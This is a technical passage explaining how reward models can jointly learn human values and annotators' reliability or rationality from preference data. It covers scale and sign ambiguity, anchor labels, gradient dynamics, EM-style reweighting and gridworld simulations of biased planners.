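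One threshold would fix the zero point but not the scale, because we could multiply every mean's distance from the threshold and every standard deviation by the same factor without changing any probability. With two thresholds, the distance between them sets the scale. In principle, the anchor labels determine r and s without any comparisons, and adding comparisons makes the estimates more precise. But in Fang and colleagues' theorem, the rate at which the error shrinks depends on the size of the smaller dataset, so more comparisons cannot make up for having too few anchor labels.

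The estimated standard deviation is more sensitive to error when the thresholds are close together. If the estimate of q₂ in the example were one percentage point too high, the estimated standard deviation would rise from 2 to 2.06. With thresholds at −0.1 and 0.1, the same error would raise it to 3.3. Very distant thresholds don't help either, because almost every answer falls on the same side of them.

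Human raters could supply the anchor labels, but existing preference datasets mostly lack them. Fang and colleagues generated theirs with a separate reward model, Skywork, and with two DeepSeek language models as judges, which scored each answer from 1 to 10 on six qualities. The researchers averaged the judges' scores with weights of 25% each for following instructions and factual correctness, 20% for completeness, and 10% each for clarity, conciseness and safety. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles, so a "good" answer is one that scores in the top quarter. Which answers count as good, and the zero point and unit of the learned values, therefore depend on another AI system's scores and, for the judges, on the weights the researchers chose.

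These sources also don't fully meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem treats each anchor label as a fresh sample of the impression an answer makes, so a controversial answer should sometimes get a high label and sometimes a low one. The DeepSeek judges ran at temperature zero, a setting that makes a language model give nearly the same output every time, and a reward model's score does not vary at all. Their labels therefore show how the source rates an answer but give little or no information about how much people disagree over it. The comparisons still contain that information, but the learned standard deviation probably also reflects how hard it is to predict the source's verdict from the text.

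If a source rated everything backwards, the comparisons would at least visibly conflict with the anchor labels, because noise in the Gaussian model cannot reverse a preference.

### Several people judging the same items

When several people judge the same pairs, their rates of agreement contain information about each person's reliability, even if nobody knows the right answers. Suppose that each pair has one right answer, that annotator i gives it with probability ηᵢ, and that the annotators' errors are independent. Let aᵢ = 2ηᵢ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect annotator, 0 for a random one and −1 for one who is always wrong. For annotators 1 and 2, let c₁₂ be the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement. Then

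c₁₂ = a₁a₂

Two annotators provide one equation for two unknowns. If they agree on 74% of pairs, their reliabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.99 and 0.745. A third annotator brings the number of equations to three, and combining them gives

a₁² = c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃

Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66% of the time, and 2 and 3 agree 62% of the time. The values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so a₁² is 0.64. The three reliabilities are either 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, or 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Only the first set fits the assumption that average reliability is above one half.

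This method fails when annotators share the same errors. If all three annotators pick the longer answer, they agree every time, so the formula gives each of them perfect reliability and the value model learns that people value length. The method can also underestimate reliability because it assumes that each pair has one right answer. For example, each annotator might independently prefer the better answer 90% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model allows, and record that preference correctly 90% of the time. The formula then attributes both kinds of variation to recording errors and estimates reliability as 0.82 instead of 0.9.

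Annotators may also be more reliable on some topics than on others. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) gives each annotator a separate β for each category of question, so a musician could have a high β for jazz and a low one for petrol prices. It uses a single value model, a weighted sum of text features, for every category. If the same features matter in several categories, the shared model can link the sign of β in one category to its sign in another, which comparisons within single prompts cannot do. The main theory assumes the β values are known. When they are unknown, Liu and colleagues estimate them from earlier preference data, but someone still has to specify the sign of those estimates.

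The majority assumption is contentious when people differ in taste. If 60% of annotators like brief answers and 40% like detailed ones, a method that makes this assumption classifies the 40% as unreliable. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) instead treats the differences as real and aims to recover the average of people's values. It proves that its estimator ranks options in the same order as this average if the differences between people are symmetric.

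Symmetry matters because without it the majority and the average can disagree. If nine people prefer A by 1 point and one person prefers B by 20, the majority favours A and the average favours B. Even with symmetry, when values are a weighted sum of features, the estimator recovers the relative sizes of the average weights but not their overall scale.

### Response times

Designers can also record how long each choice takes. Psychologists often describe quick choices with the drift–diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, each a distance a from the starting point. A more cautious person has a larger a. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate v, which grows with the value gap. If the noise has a variance of one per second, then

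P(A over B) = σ(2av) and mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Choices alone determine only the product av, just as they determine only the product of β and the gap. Adding the times separates the two factors.

| Caution, a | Drift rate, v | Choices of A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.8 seconds |
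| 2 | 0.5 | 88% | 3.0 seconds |

When someone chooses A 88% of the time, fast responses indicate a strong pull towards A, while slow responses indicate a weak pull and a careful person. Response times identify the drift rate, which also depends on how well the person turns a difference in value into evidence. A distracted person's drift rate for a value difference of 2 may be no higher than an attentive person's for a difference of 1. Response times therefore help when caution varies between people or comparisons, but not when attention does, unless designers can measure attention separately.

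Response times also don't resolve the sign flip. Someone who drifts towards A and reports A gives the same answers, and takes just as long, as someone who drifts equally fast towards B and always reports the opposite.

The formula covers only the time spent deciding. A person who compares two chatbot answers spends much of the time reading, so designers would have to estimate the reading time and subtract it. If they subtracted too little for long answers, the model would count the remaining reading time as indecision and underestimate how strongly people feel about those answers.

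## Theory: how gradient updates share out the signal, and when they are stable

Assumptions and anchors can single out one combination of values and answering habits as correct, but a program still has to reach it in small steps from some starting point. When several combinations fit the feedback equally well, the starting point and the step sizes determine which one the program ends up with.

### One error, two gradients

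Consider again the person who prefers A to B in 88% of trials. Write r for the score gap r_A − r_B, so that the model predicts σ(βr), and e for the prediction error, which is the observed share of A minus the predicted share. Each step of gradient descent then makes these changes:

change in r = h · e · β

change in β = h · e · r

Here h is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. The formulas follow from the chain rule, because the fit depends only on the product βr. A small increase in r raises the product by β times that increase, and a small increase in β raises it by r times that increase.

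Each parameter's update is therefore the same error multiplied by the other parameter, so the smaller parameter receives the larger update. With β = 3 and r = 0.1, the model predicts 57% and the error is 0.31. The step adds 0.92h to r but only 0.03h to β. If r starts at zero, β does not change in the first step. If both start at zero, neither ever changes, and the model keeps predicting 50%.

Hosseini and colleagues encountered a version of this problem. They start each expert's trust coefficient, which plays the role of β, at 0.01, leaving the value model with almost no gradient. To fix this, they divide all the coefficients by the largest, so every expert starts with an effective coefficient of 1.

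### The starting point selects the solution

If the steps are so small that the parameters change continuously, β² grows at a rate of 2β · er and r² at a rate of 2r · eβ. These rates are equal, so β² − r² keeps its starting value. The data fix the product βr at about 2, and these two constraints determine where training ends.

| Start (β, r) | β² − r² | End (β, r) | Better answer, according to the model |
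|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1.60, 1.25) | A |
| (3, 0) | 9 | (3.07, 0.65) | A |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1.60, −1.25) | B |
| (1, −2) | −3 | (−1, −2) | B |

All four solutions predict 88%. In the last row, β starts positive but ends negative. Because r² always exceeds β² by 3, r can never pass through zero, so β changes sign instead. In general, whichever parameter starts with the larger absolute value keeps its sign. Starting β above zero therefore rules out the sign flip only if the scores also start close together.

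The same law holds in neural networks, where the weights of successive layers multiply one another. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) proves it for each unit of a network with one hidden layer. The squared outgoing weight minus the squared length of the incoming weight vector stays constant, and if the two are equal at the start, the outgoing weight never changes sign. In joint learning, if the value model is a weighted sum of text features, the constant is β² minus the sum of the squared feature weights. With several people, the sum of their squared β values replaces β². This still constrains the sum, but an individual's β can change sign.

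Many programs start training from small random parameter values. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the layers of a linear network then stay at nearly equal strengths as they grow. In the example, a shift of 0.02 in the starting value of β can reverse the sign of both learned parameters. With r starting at 0, both reach about 1.41 when β starts at 0.01 and about −1.41 when β starts at −0.01.

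Hosseini and colleagues tested how much the starting scores matter when several experts give feedback. They simulated four experts with a known true reward and trained the model 200 times for each mix of experts. They counted a run as correct if the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one. In some runs the scores all started at zero, and in others they started at random values with a typical gap of 1.4.

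| Experts | Correct, scores starting at zero | Correct, large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 answering at random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

When the scores start at zero and every expert has equal trust, the first step moves the scores in the majority's direction. Trust then rises for the experts who agree with the scores, which reinforces that direction. With a large random start, the scores already favor a direction before any label comes in, and trust rises for whichever experts happen to agree with it. This alone would give about 50% correct runs, but the observed figures for reliable majorities are well below that, so something else must also be going wrong. The outcome depends on the size of the random start. With typical gaps of up to 0.5, at least 92% of runs with a reliable majority were correct.

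### Learning rates, large steps and perfectly consistent people

Designers often give the two models different learning rates. If h_β and h_r are the rates, the constant becomes β²/h_β − r²/h_r. Starting from β = 1 and r = 0, the same 88% then leads to these results:

| Learning rate of β | Final β | Final r |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (β stays fixed) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| A tenth of r's | 1.14 | 1.75 |
| Equal to r's | 1.60 | 1.25 |
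| Ten times r's | 2.62 | 0.76 |

*Get rich quick* (2024) gives exact solutions for a small model of this kind with unequal starting sizes and learning rates. Designers usually choose learning rates to make training fast and smooth, but here the choice also changes the apparent strength of the preference by a factor of more than two. This matters whenever the scores are weighed against something in fixed units, such as the drift penalty in chatbot training. Hosseini and colleagues set the learning rate for trust to a tenth of the value model's.

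The choice of optimizer has a similar effect. Adam, a variant of gradient descent, makes parameters move at similar speeds. If β and r moved at exactly the same speed, β − r would stay constant instead of β² − r², and training would end at β = 2 and r = 1.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) proves the conservation law for continuous updates. Real programs take finite steps, and *Get rich quick* points out that these steps and random sampling of the data disrupt the law. In the two-parameter example, if both parameters update at once, each step multiplies β² − r² by 1 − h²e². With h = 0.1 and an error of e = 0.38, one step removes about 0.14% of this difference. If the program trains on one comparison at a time, the error never settles at zero, because each label is either A or B and the prediction is 88%. The difference then halves roughly every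 650 steps, so the starting scale gradually loses its influence over a long run. The starting sign still matters, because β and r only become more equal in size.

Steps that are too large overshoot. Near a solution that predicts probability p, training on the average error settles only if

h < 2 / (p(1 − p)(β² + r²))

The learning rate limit is about 4.6 for the solution at (1.60, 1.25), about 1.9 for (3.07, 0.65), and about 0.19 for a very lopsided solution such as (10, 0.2). All three fit the data equally well, but a learning rate of 1 would work for the first two and make the third oscillate.

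Weight decay, another common setting, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves, for a broad family of models that multiply blocks of parameters, that decay of strength λ makes the imbalance between blocks shrink in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is training time. With λ = 0.01, training from β = 1 or β = 3 eventually reaches the same solution, with β and r both at about 1.38 and a prediction of 87%. The decay worsens the fit by one percentage point. Starting from β = −1 leads to about −1.38 for both, because weight decay depends on the size of the parameters and not their sign. Weight decay therefore sets the scale by convention, but the sign still depends on the starting point.

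Perfectly consistent people cause a different problem. If someone chooses A every time, no finite product βr predicts that exactly. The error shrinks but stays positive, so β and r keep growing, though ever more slowly. Predicting A with 99% probability takes a product of 4.6, and 99.9% takes 6.9. Their final values therefore depend mainly on when training stops. With several people, the consistent ones also gain too much influence, because each comparison moves the scores in proportion to that person's coefficient. Hosseini and colleagues note that a few mispredicted comparisons from a highly trusted expert can then dominate training. To prevent this, they pass each coefficient through a function that levels off at 1 and −1 before dividing by the largest. Shejole and colleagues instead mildly penalize large scores and coefficients.

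### Alternating updates with a guarantee

Liu, Lu and Sun, in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, prove that under certain conditions training finds the truth when there are many parameters and limited data, which none of the above shows. Their value model is a weighted sum of text features, with weights θ. Their β is the formula with one coefficient fixed at 1, so only its other weights, γ, are learned. Each round of training takes one gradient step on θ with γ held fixed, then one on γ using the new θ. The paper's pseudocode leaves out the fixed term, although the derivation in the appendix includes it. Implementing the pseudocode literally would bring back the scale and sign ambiguity.

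The procedure alternates between θ and γ because the loss is convex in each when the other is fixed, so a downhill path can't end in a poor local minimum when updating either one. The loss is not convex in both together. If it were, the midpoint of two best solutions would be just as good. In the two-parameter example, (1, 2) and (−1, −2) both fit the 88% perfectly, but their midpoint, (0, 0), predicts 50%.

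The theorem requires sufficiently varied texts and annotators, enough data, small learning rates, a start near the true parameters, and weak coupling. Coupling measures how much a change in γ alters the gradient for θ, and vice versa. It is strong when a change in the response model can have the same effect as a change in the values. For example, raising everyone's β has the same effect as stretching all the scores. The effect of a feature that raises β for half of the annotators and lowers it for the other half is much harder to reproduce by changing the scores. The coupling nearly vanishes if β is close to 1 for everyone, annotators' features are independent of the texts they see, and the designers centre those features on zero. With equal numbers of experts and non-experts, for example, centring changes the values of an expertise indicator from 1 and 0 to +½ and −½.

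The theorem applies only if the coupling is very weak, less than λ/(6c₀), where λ measures how varied the data are in the less varied of the two blocks. The constant c₀ equals 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the most extreme prediction that the assumed limits on weights and features allow. Since c₀ is never below 4, the coupling must always be less than λ/24. If predictions can reach 99%, it must be less than about λ/600. More features also allow more extreme predictions. In the paper's application to chatbot ratings, with 2,048 text features and 38 annotator features, the log-odds of the most extreme allowed prediction contain a factor of about 280, and c₀ grows exponentially with those log-odds. The theorem probably offers no guarantee there, although training may still work, since the condition is sufficient rather than necessary.

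If the conditions hold, then after T rounds with n comparisons,

squared error ≤ ρᵀb² + c · log(1/δ) / ((1 − ρ)n)

with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/n. Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1, b limits how far from the truth training may start, and c is a constant. The first term is the error left over from stopping early, and it shrinks geometrically. With ρ = 0.9 and b = 1, it falls to about 0.005 after 50 rounds and 0.00003 after 100. The second term is the error from having limited data, and further training cannot reduce it. Halving the typical error takes about four times as many comparisons. A value of ρ near 1 makes both terms worse.

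The theorem doesn't provide a way to find a starting point near the true solution. It also doesn't cover runs that start near the reversed solution, and the anchor won't necessarily correct them. The anchor ensures that the reversed solution fits worse than the true one, but small downhill steps may not lead from one to the other.

Liu, Lu and Sun also derive confidence intervals for the learned scores, and these are wider because the program has to estimate the annotators' rationality. Statisticians measure the information that data carry about a parameter by how sharply the fit worsens as the parameter moves away from its best value. With one value weight and one response weight, the information left for the value weight is

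I_θθ − I_θγ² / I_γγ

Suppose the data contain 10 units of information about the value weight and 5 about the response weight, and the cross term I_θγ is 5. Then 10 − 5²/5 = 5 units remain for the value weight, and its interval is √2, or about 1.4, times as wide as it would be if the response weight were known. If the cross term is zero, the interval does not widen. The formula also reflects the scale ambiguity. For a single comparison with no anchor, the three terms are proportional to β², r² and βr, so the remaining information is β² − (βr)²/r² = 0 and the interval is infinitely wide.

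Liu, Lu and Sun checked the intervals on simulated data with five unknown weights. They generated 2,000 datasets of each size and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true value.

| | 200 comparisons | 400 comparisons | 600 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage for the weights | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| Average width for the weights | 2.55 | 1.64 | 1.26 |
| Coverage for four example scores | 91.7–94.3% | 92.2–92.3% | 94.9–95.3% |

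Coverage for the weights is close to the target throughout. A system would use the scores, and their intervals miss nearly 8% of the time at 400 comparisons instead of 5%. With 2,000 datasets, that gap is too large to be chance. The intervals are also wide: the true weights lie between 0.25 and 0.5, but at 600 comparisons an interval of average width centred on the truth would still include zero.

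The method mostly works in the simulation, even though the simulation violates some of the theorem's conditions. The features are unbounded, and training starts from random weights between −1 and 1 instead of from a point known to be near the truth. This suggests that the conditions are stricter than necessary. However, every weight starts within 1.5 of its true value, and the response model has the right form and the right fixed coefficient. The intervals account only for sampling error. If the annotators whom the anchor treats as sensible actually answered backwards, the method would report narrow intervals around reversed scores.

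Shejole and colleagues prove that their version of EM raises the likelihood with every round until it reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, though this may not be the best solution. Each round replaces the logistic loss with a simpler quadratic one, then alternates between solving exactly for the workers' coefficients and for the scores, so there is no learning rate to choose. A further theorem shows that each round comes close to the best solution of its own quadratic problem, but the theorem assumes that every score lies between −0.1 and 0.1. With coefficients of at most 1, it covers only choices with probabilities between about 45% and 55%.

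### Weights that judge the labels

The methods above estimate how reliable people are in general. *RE-PO* also estimates whether each individual label is correct. It trains a chatbot directly on comparisons, using the chatbot's own probabilities for the two answers in place of a separate value model. Let p be the probability that this model gives to the recorded preference, and η the annotator's reliability. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label is correct is

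w = ηp / (ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p))

This is the estimation half of EM. In the refitting half, the program trains the model on the recorded preference with weight w and on the opposite preference with weight 1 − w. It then sets each annotator's η to the average w of their labels. In practice, it does this in small batches and moves η only a tenth of the way to each new average.

A label to which the model gives a high probability keeps nearly all its weight. With η = 0.9 and p = 0.8, w is 0.72/0.74 = 0.97. If p is only 0.05, w falls to 0.045/0.14 = 0.32, and the opposite preference gets a weight of 0.68. *RE-PO* describes low weights as flipping the direction of training. Whether they do depends on the net push on the score gap, which is w − p.

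| Model's probability for the label, p | Weight, w (η = 0.9) | Net push towards the label, w − p | Push in plain Bradley–Terry, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.999 |

At p = 0.05, the net update still moves the model towards the label, because the model gives the opposite preference a probability of 95% and the weights give it only 68%. For any η above one half, a freshly computed w is always larger than p, so the update moves the model towards the label. A label can move the model away from it only if η falls below one half, or if other data raise p above a w that the program has not recomputed.

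However, the weights can reinforce the model's mistakes. When the model is almost certain and wrong, a contradicting label has less than a hundredth of its usual effect, as the last row of the table shows. Updating η can then make correct labels push the model in the wrong direction. Suppose the annotator picks A 88% of the time, η starts at 0.9, and the model wrongly gives A a probability of 0.05. The labels for A get a weight of 0.32 and the labels for B get 0.99, so the average is 0.40. If η is set to this average, which implies that the annotator is wrong more often than right, the labels for A get a weight of 0.03 in the next round. This is below the model's probability of 0.05, so they push the model further towards B. If the model's probability is held at 0.05, η falls to 0.14 after the second round and settles near 0.08.

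Moving η only a tenth of the way at a time slows this process, but η still drops below one half after nine batches if the model is held fixed and every batch has the same mix of labels. The outcome therefore depends on whether training corrects the model faster than it lowers the trust placed in the annotator.

*RE-PO* proves that its updates recover the true reliabilities from any starting value of η between 0 and 1, provided that the model already matches the true preferences, the data is unlimited, and the preferences are not all 50–50. The proof holds the model's probabilities fixed. The likelihood then has a single peak as a function of η, and each update moves η towards that peak. If the model is correct, the peak is at the true reliability.

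Only the last step of this proof uses the assumption that the model is correct. If we replace the model with one that gives 1 − p wherever the correct model gives p, the likelihood still has a single peak, but the same updates converge to 1 − η. An annotator who is right 90% of the time then gets an estimated reliability of 10%. The theorem also assumes that the values are known, so it does not show that a program can learn the values and the reliability together.

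The paper acknowledges part of this problem. It says that a badly misaligned starting model might cause the procedure to put high confidence in incorrect labels and fail to remove the noise, and it leaves a guarantee for that case to future work. The severity depends on the training method. Direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the methods that *RE-PO* modifies, scores an answer by how much more probable the model has made it since training began. At the first step, every gap is therefore zero and every p is one half, however bad the starting model is. Each label gets a weight of η, and the model follows the labels if η is above one half. Other methods that *RE-PO* modifies, such as SimPO, score answers by the model's current probabilities, so a bad starting model affects the weights from the first batch.

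*RE-PO* also checked the estimates with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. It simulated one or two annotators using copies of a dataset with varying amounts of added noise, and treated labels from GPT-4o as the truth. The estimated reliabilities stayed close to the true ones as the noise increased. This supports the theorem in favourable conditions, but the experiment did not include a model that started out confidently wrong. The starting value of η may also matter in practice. In one set of runs, the chatbot's win rate on a benchmark was 35.5% when η started at 0.9 and about 31% when it started at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99. Some of that difference may be noise, since the paper reported no repeat runs.

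*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, which gives each comparison its own reliability, describes another loop. When the program reduces the weight of labels that contradict the model, the remaining labels agree with the model better, and the next fit produces larger gaps between the answers' scores. Suppose the program reduces the weight of any label that the model contradicts by more than 1 point. A label contradicted by 0.6 points keeps its full weight at first. If refitting doubles all the gaps, the contradiction grows to 1.2 points and that label loses weight too, even though the model ranks the answers as before. To break the loop, the method divides each gap by the typical spread of the gaps before it computes the weights.

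A label whose reliability falls below one half pushes the model in the opposite direction here, so a good initial fit is essential. The program first fits a plain DPO model that treats every label as correct, then starts estimating reliabilities. The paper proves that the learned direction of the values and the reliabilities both converge to the truth even when a fixed share of the labels are flipped. The proof assumes that the initial fit points in the right direction and that true score gaps grow faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For 10,000 comparisons that logarithm is about 9, and at a gap of 9 people would choose the better answer more than 99.9% of the time. The proof therefore applies to errors in recording clear preferences and has little bearing on close calls, which are common when people compare two good chatbot answers.

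### Simultaneous, alternating and two-stage training

A program can update both models in every step, alternate between them, or finish estimating reliability before it trains the value model. With tiny steps, simultaneous and alternating updates follow almost the same path. If each turn runs to completion, however, the model trained first fits as much of the signal as it can, and only the remaining error is left for the other. In the two-parameter example, starting from β = 1 and r = 0, a complete fit of r gives r = 2 and matches the 88% exactly. No error remains, so β stays at 1. Simultaneous updates from the same start end at β = 1.60 and r = 1.25.

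With several annotators, the order has a larger effect. If the value model goes first and everyone starts with the same β, it learns the majority's preferences, and each person's reliability is then estimated by how well they agree with the majority. This protects against a bad random start, but a minority with consistent tastes looks unreliable from the first round. Simultaneous training with scores that start at zero behaves similarly, as the experiments by Hosseini and colleagues show. If the response model goes first, it learns nothing when the initial scores are zero, and when they are random it rates whoever happens to agree with them as reliable.

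*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* first uses EM to estimate every annotator's confusion matrix and the true preference in each comparison from the labels alone. It then picks the most probable preference for each pair, drops the pairs for which a tie is most probable, and trains the chatbot on the rest. The reliability estimates are final before this training begins, so the chatbot's mistakes can't cause the labels that contradict them to be discounted.

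Separating the two stages has drawbacks. The first stage needs several people to judge the same pairs, whereas a joint model can also learn about an annotator from pairs that nobody else saw, by using what it has learned about similar texts. The second stage cannot correct mistakes made in the first, such as a bias that most annotators share. Picking the most probable preference also discards the degree of confidence, so a pair with a 55% estimate counts as much as one with 99%. The first stage could keep that information by passing the probabilities on as weights that the chatbot's training cannot change.

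## Simulation: experiments in which the true values are known

Simulations let researchers check learned values directly, which studies with people can't do because nobody can observe a real person's true values. A program takes the place of the person. Researchers choose its values and the rule that turns them into behaviour, show the learner only the behaviour, and then compare the learned values with the true ones. This lets them detect when a value function and response model together fit the behaviour well but the learned values are wrong.

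### Learning how a simulated person plans

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a neural network could learn a person's biases without being given a list of possible biases. Their simulated people move around gridworlds, maps of 14 × 14 squares. Seven squares carry a reward or penalty, walls fill at most half of the map, and a move sometimes slips sideways. The learner is given the map and how the person would act on each square, but not the rewards.

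The response model here is a planner, which takes a map and its rewards and returns the probability of each action on each square. Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network. Value iteration is a standard algorithm that finds the future reward available from each square by repeatedly updating each square's estimate from those of its neighbours. The network runs ten rounds of similar updates but has adjustable weights, so training can turn it into a planner that is short-sighted or misjudges the risk of slipping. Gradient descent can adjust the planner, the rewards, or both at once.

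Since behaviour alone cannot separate values from biases, Shah and colleagues tried two anchors:

- **Known rewards.** The learner gets the person's behaviour and the true rewards on 7,000 maps and fits the planner to them. It then freezes the planner and infers the rewards on 1,000 other maps.
- **A nearly optimal person.** The learner never sees the person's rewards. It first trains the planner to imitate an optimal agent on 7,000 simulated maps and uses it to make a first estimate of the person's rewards. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour on 8,000 maps.

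Both methods assume that the person plans the same way on every map. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different tasks.

They simulated twelve people. One plans optimally, and five have a systematic bias:

- The naive discounter overvalues immediate rewards without foreseeing it, so it sets out for a large reward and stops at a small one on the way.
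- The sophisticated discounter foresees the temptation and takes a longer, riskier route around it.
- The myopic person plans only a few steps ahead.
- The overconfident person underestimates the risk of slipping and walks close to penalties.
- The underconfident person overestimates that risk and makes needless detours.

The other six are noisy versions of these. They choose each action with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the future reward they expect from it. This is called Boltzmann rationality, and the Bradley–Terry model is the case with two options.

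Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much true reward an optimal planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over ten random seeds. The table also averages their individual results over the six people without noise and the six with it.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal planning | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
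| Assume Boltzmann noise | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Learn both together from an optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Learn both together without that start | 3% | 3% | 2.6% |

The first two methods use the same kind of network, trained to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann planner and then frozen. Joint learning from an optimal start beats both on average, but in each column it roughly matches the better of the two. Five of the six people without noise have a systematic bias, and for this group joint learning does no better than assuming they plan optimally. It seems to have learned mainly how random each person is, with little sign that it corrected for the biases. That is still useful to a designer who doesn't know whether people are noisy, since the wrong assumption loses about 12 points in one case and nearly 40 in the other.

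The score may also be too coarse to show when a bias has been corrected. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI alignment podcast AXRP, Rohin Shah said the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. A biased person who takes a strange route but ends up on the best square still reveals where that square is.

Known rewards helped less than Shah and colleagues had expected. Their three-point advantage over joint learning comes entirely from the two noisy discounters, for whom known rewards gave scores of 98.5% and 98.8%, compared with 75.8% and 77.0% for joint learning. For the other ten simulated people, joint learning did slightly better, at 88.4% against 87.7%. Shah and colleagues suggest that the optimal start is itself informative, because most of their simulated people are close to optimal.

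### The best predictions came with useless rewards

Without the optimal start, joint learning earned 2.6% of the possible reward, and a version that alternated between the two models earned −3.9%, a net penalty. Shah told Filan that the learned rewards were close to arbitrary. Rewards and penalties were roughly balanced on these maps, so planning with arbitrary rewards should earn about zero.

Shah and colleagues also moved the walls, kept the rewards in place, and tested how well each method predicted the person's actions. Joint learning without the optimal start gave the best predictions for all twelve people. For the optimal person, it was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% with the optimal start. A developer who chose between these methods by their predictions on new maps would have picked one that learned nearly worthless rewards. With real people, such predictions are often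 the only available test.

One possible explanation is that the planner and the rewards adapted to each other in a way that doesn't work with other planners. If the learned planner walks towards low numbers, for instance, it can still predict behaviour perfectly well, but an ordinary planner that treats the same numbers as rewards goes to the wrong places. The appendix lists exactly 2.6 ± 3.7 for each of the twelve people, which is unlikely for separately trained models unless planning on the learned rewards always led to the same behaviour. This may be a copying error, but the alternating version's scores, from −8.7% to −0.8%, support the same conclusion.

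Starting from an optimal planner also constrains the learned planner rather loosely, because the effect depends on how long training lasts and how large the steps are. Filan suggested penalizing the planner for moving away from the optimal one, and Shah agreed that this would be easier to control.

### The cost of approximate planning

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases is "dwarfed" by the loss from using a neural network as the planner. To measure that loss, they replaced the network with an exact planner that assumes optimal behaviour. For the simulated person who behaved optimally, the exact planner obtained 98.1% and the network trained on the same assumption obtained 87.3%. Using the network therefore lowered the result by about 11 percentage points, even though the assumption was correct.

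The paper gives two scores for the near-optimal method on the optimal person. The main text reports 86.2%, but the appendix lists that as the alternating version's score and gives 88.5% for joint training. The method is defined with joint training, so the main text probably reports the wrong version's score. The exact planner is about 10 to 12 points ahead of either score. The paper also says that the learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on the noisy discounters. The alternating version did, but joint training scored 75.8% on the noisy naive discounter, slightly below the 77.3% from assuming Boltzmann noise.

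Over all twelve people, the exact planner averaged 71.9%, which is 14.5 points below joint learning from an optimal start and 17.6 points below learning from known rewards. It scored between 87.5% and 98.9% on the people without noise, so their systematic biases did little harm. On the noisy people it averaged 48%, and it fell to 8.7% on two of them, probably because assuming perfect planning means treating every random step as something the person wanted.

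"Dwarfed" is therefore fair when the assumed response model is nearly right, but not when it leaves out a large source of error. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have beaten every method in the study, but the results don't include one. Shah told Filan that he had come to mostly agree that the Boltzmann model is a reasonable choice, since it gives every action some probability and better actions a higher one. He added that using it would still tend to lead to a consistent mistake being inferred as a preference.

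### How wrong can the response model be?

No response model will describe people exactly, so it matters how quickly the learned values become less accurate as the response model does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for a response model that stays fixed while the learner infers the reward. It assumes that the correct response model would recover the true reward, which sets aside the identification problem.

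The response model's error was measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of true to predicted probability, averaged over the person's actions. If someone picks A 88% of the time and the model predicts 80%, the divergence is about 0.02.

Hong and colleagues first prove a worst-case result for actions that vary continuously. For any response model, any dataset and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within the limit but leads the learner to infer a reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1 and is observed to pick 1, so the learner infers that high numbers are valuable. Low numbers are actually the valuable ones, but the person overrates a tiny interval around 1 by a factor of a billion. If that interval is a trillionth wide, the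 person chooses from it less than 0.1% of the time, so the response model is almost perfect on average. The proof places such a bias at exactly the actions in the dataset, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

Their second result rules out such cases by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters, which means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then

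expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

With unlimited data and the true reward, the wrong response model fits worse than the right one by exactly the divergence. No reward can make the wrong model fit better than the right one, so moving from the true reward to the inferred one improves the wrong model's fit by at most the divergence. Because of the curvature, a large move would improve the fit by more than that, so the inferred reward must be close to the true one.

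Suppose that a person has β = 1, the true gap between two answers is 2, and the learner assumes β = 0.7. At the true gap, the learner predicts that the person will choose the better answer with probability 80% instead of 88%, a divergence of 0.022. Between the true and inferred gaps, c is about 0.05, so the error can be at most about 0.93. The learner actually infers a gap of 2.86, so the error is 0.86, close to the bound. An error of eight percentage points in the response model therefore leads the learner to overstate the preference by 43%. Because the bound applies to the squared error, the divergence has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the maximum error.

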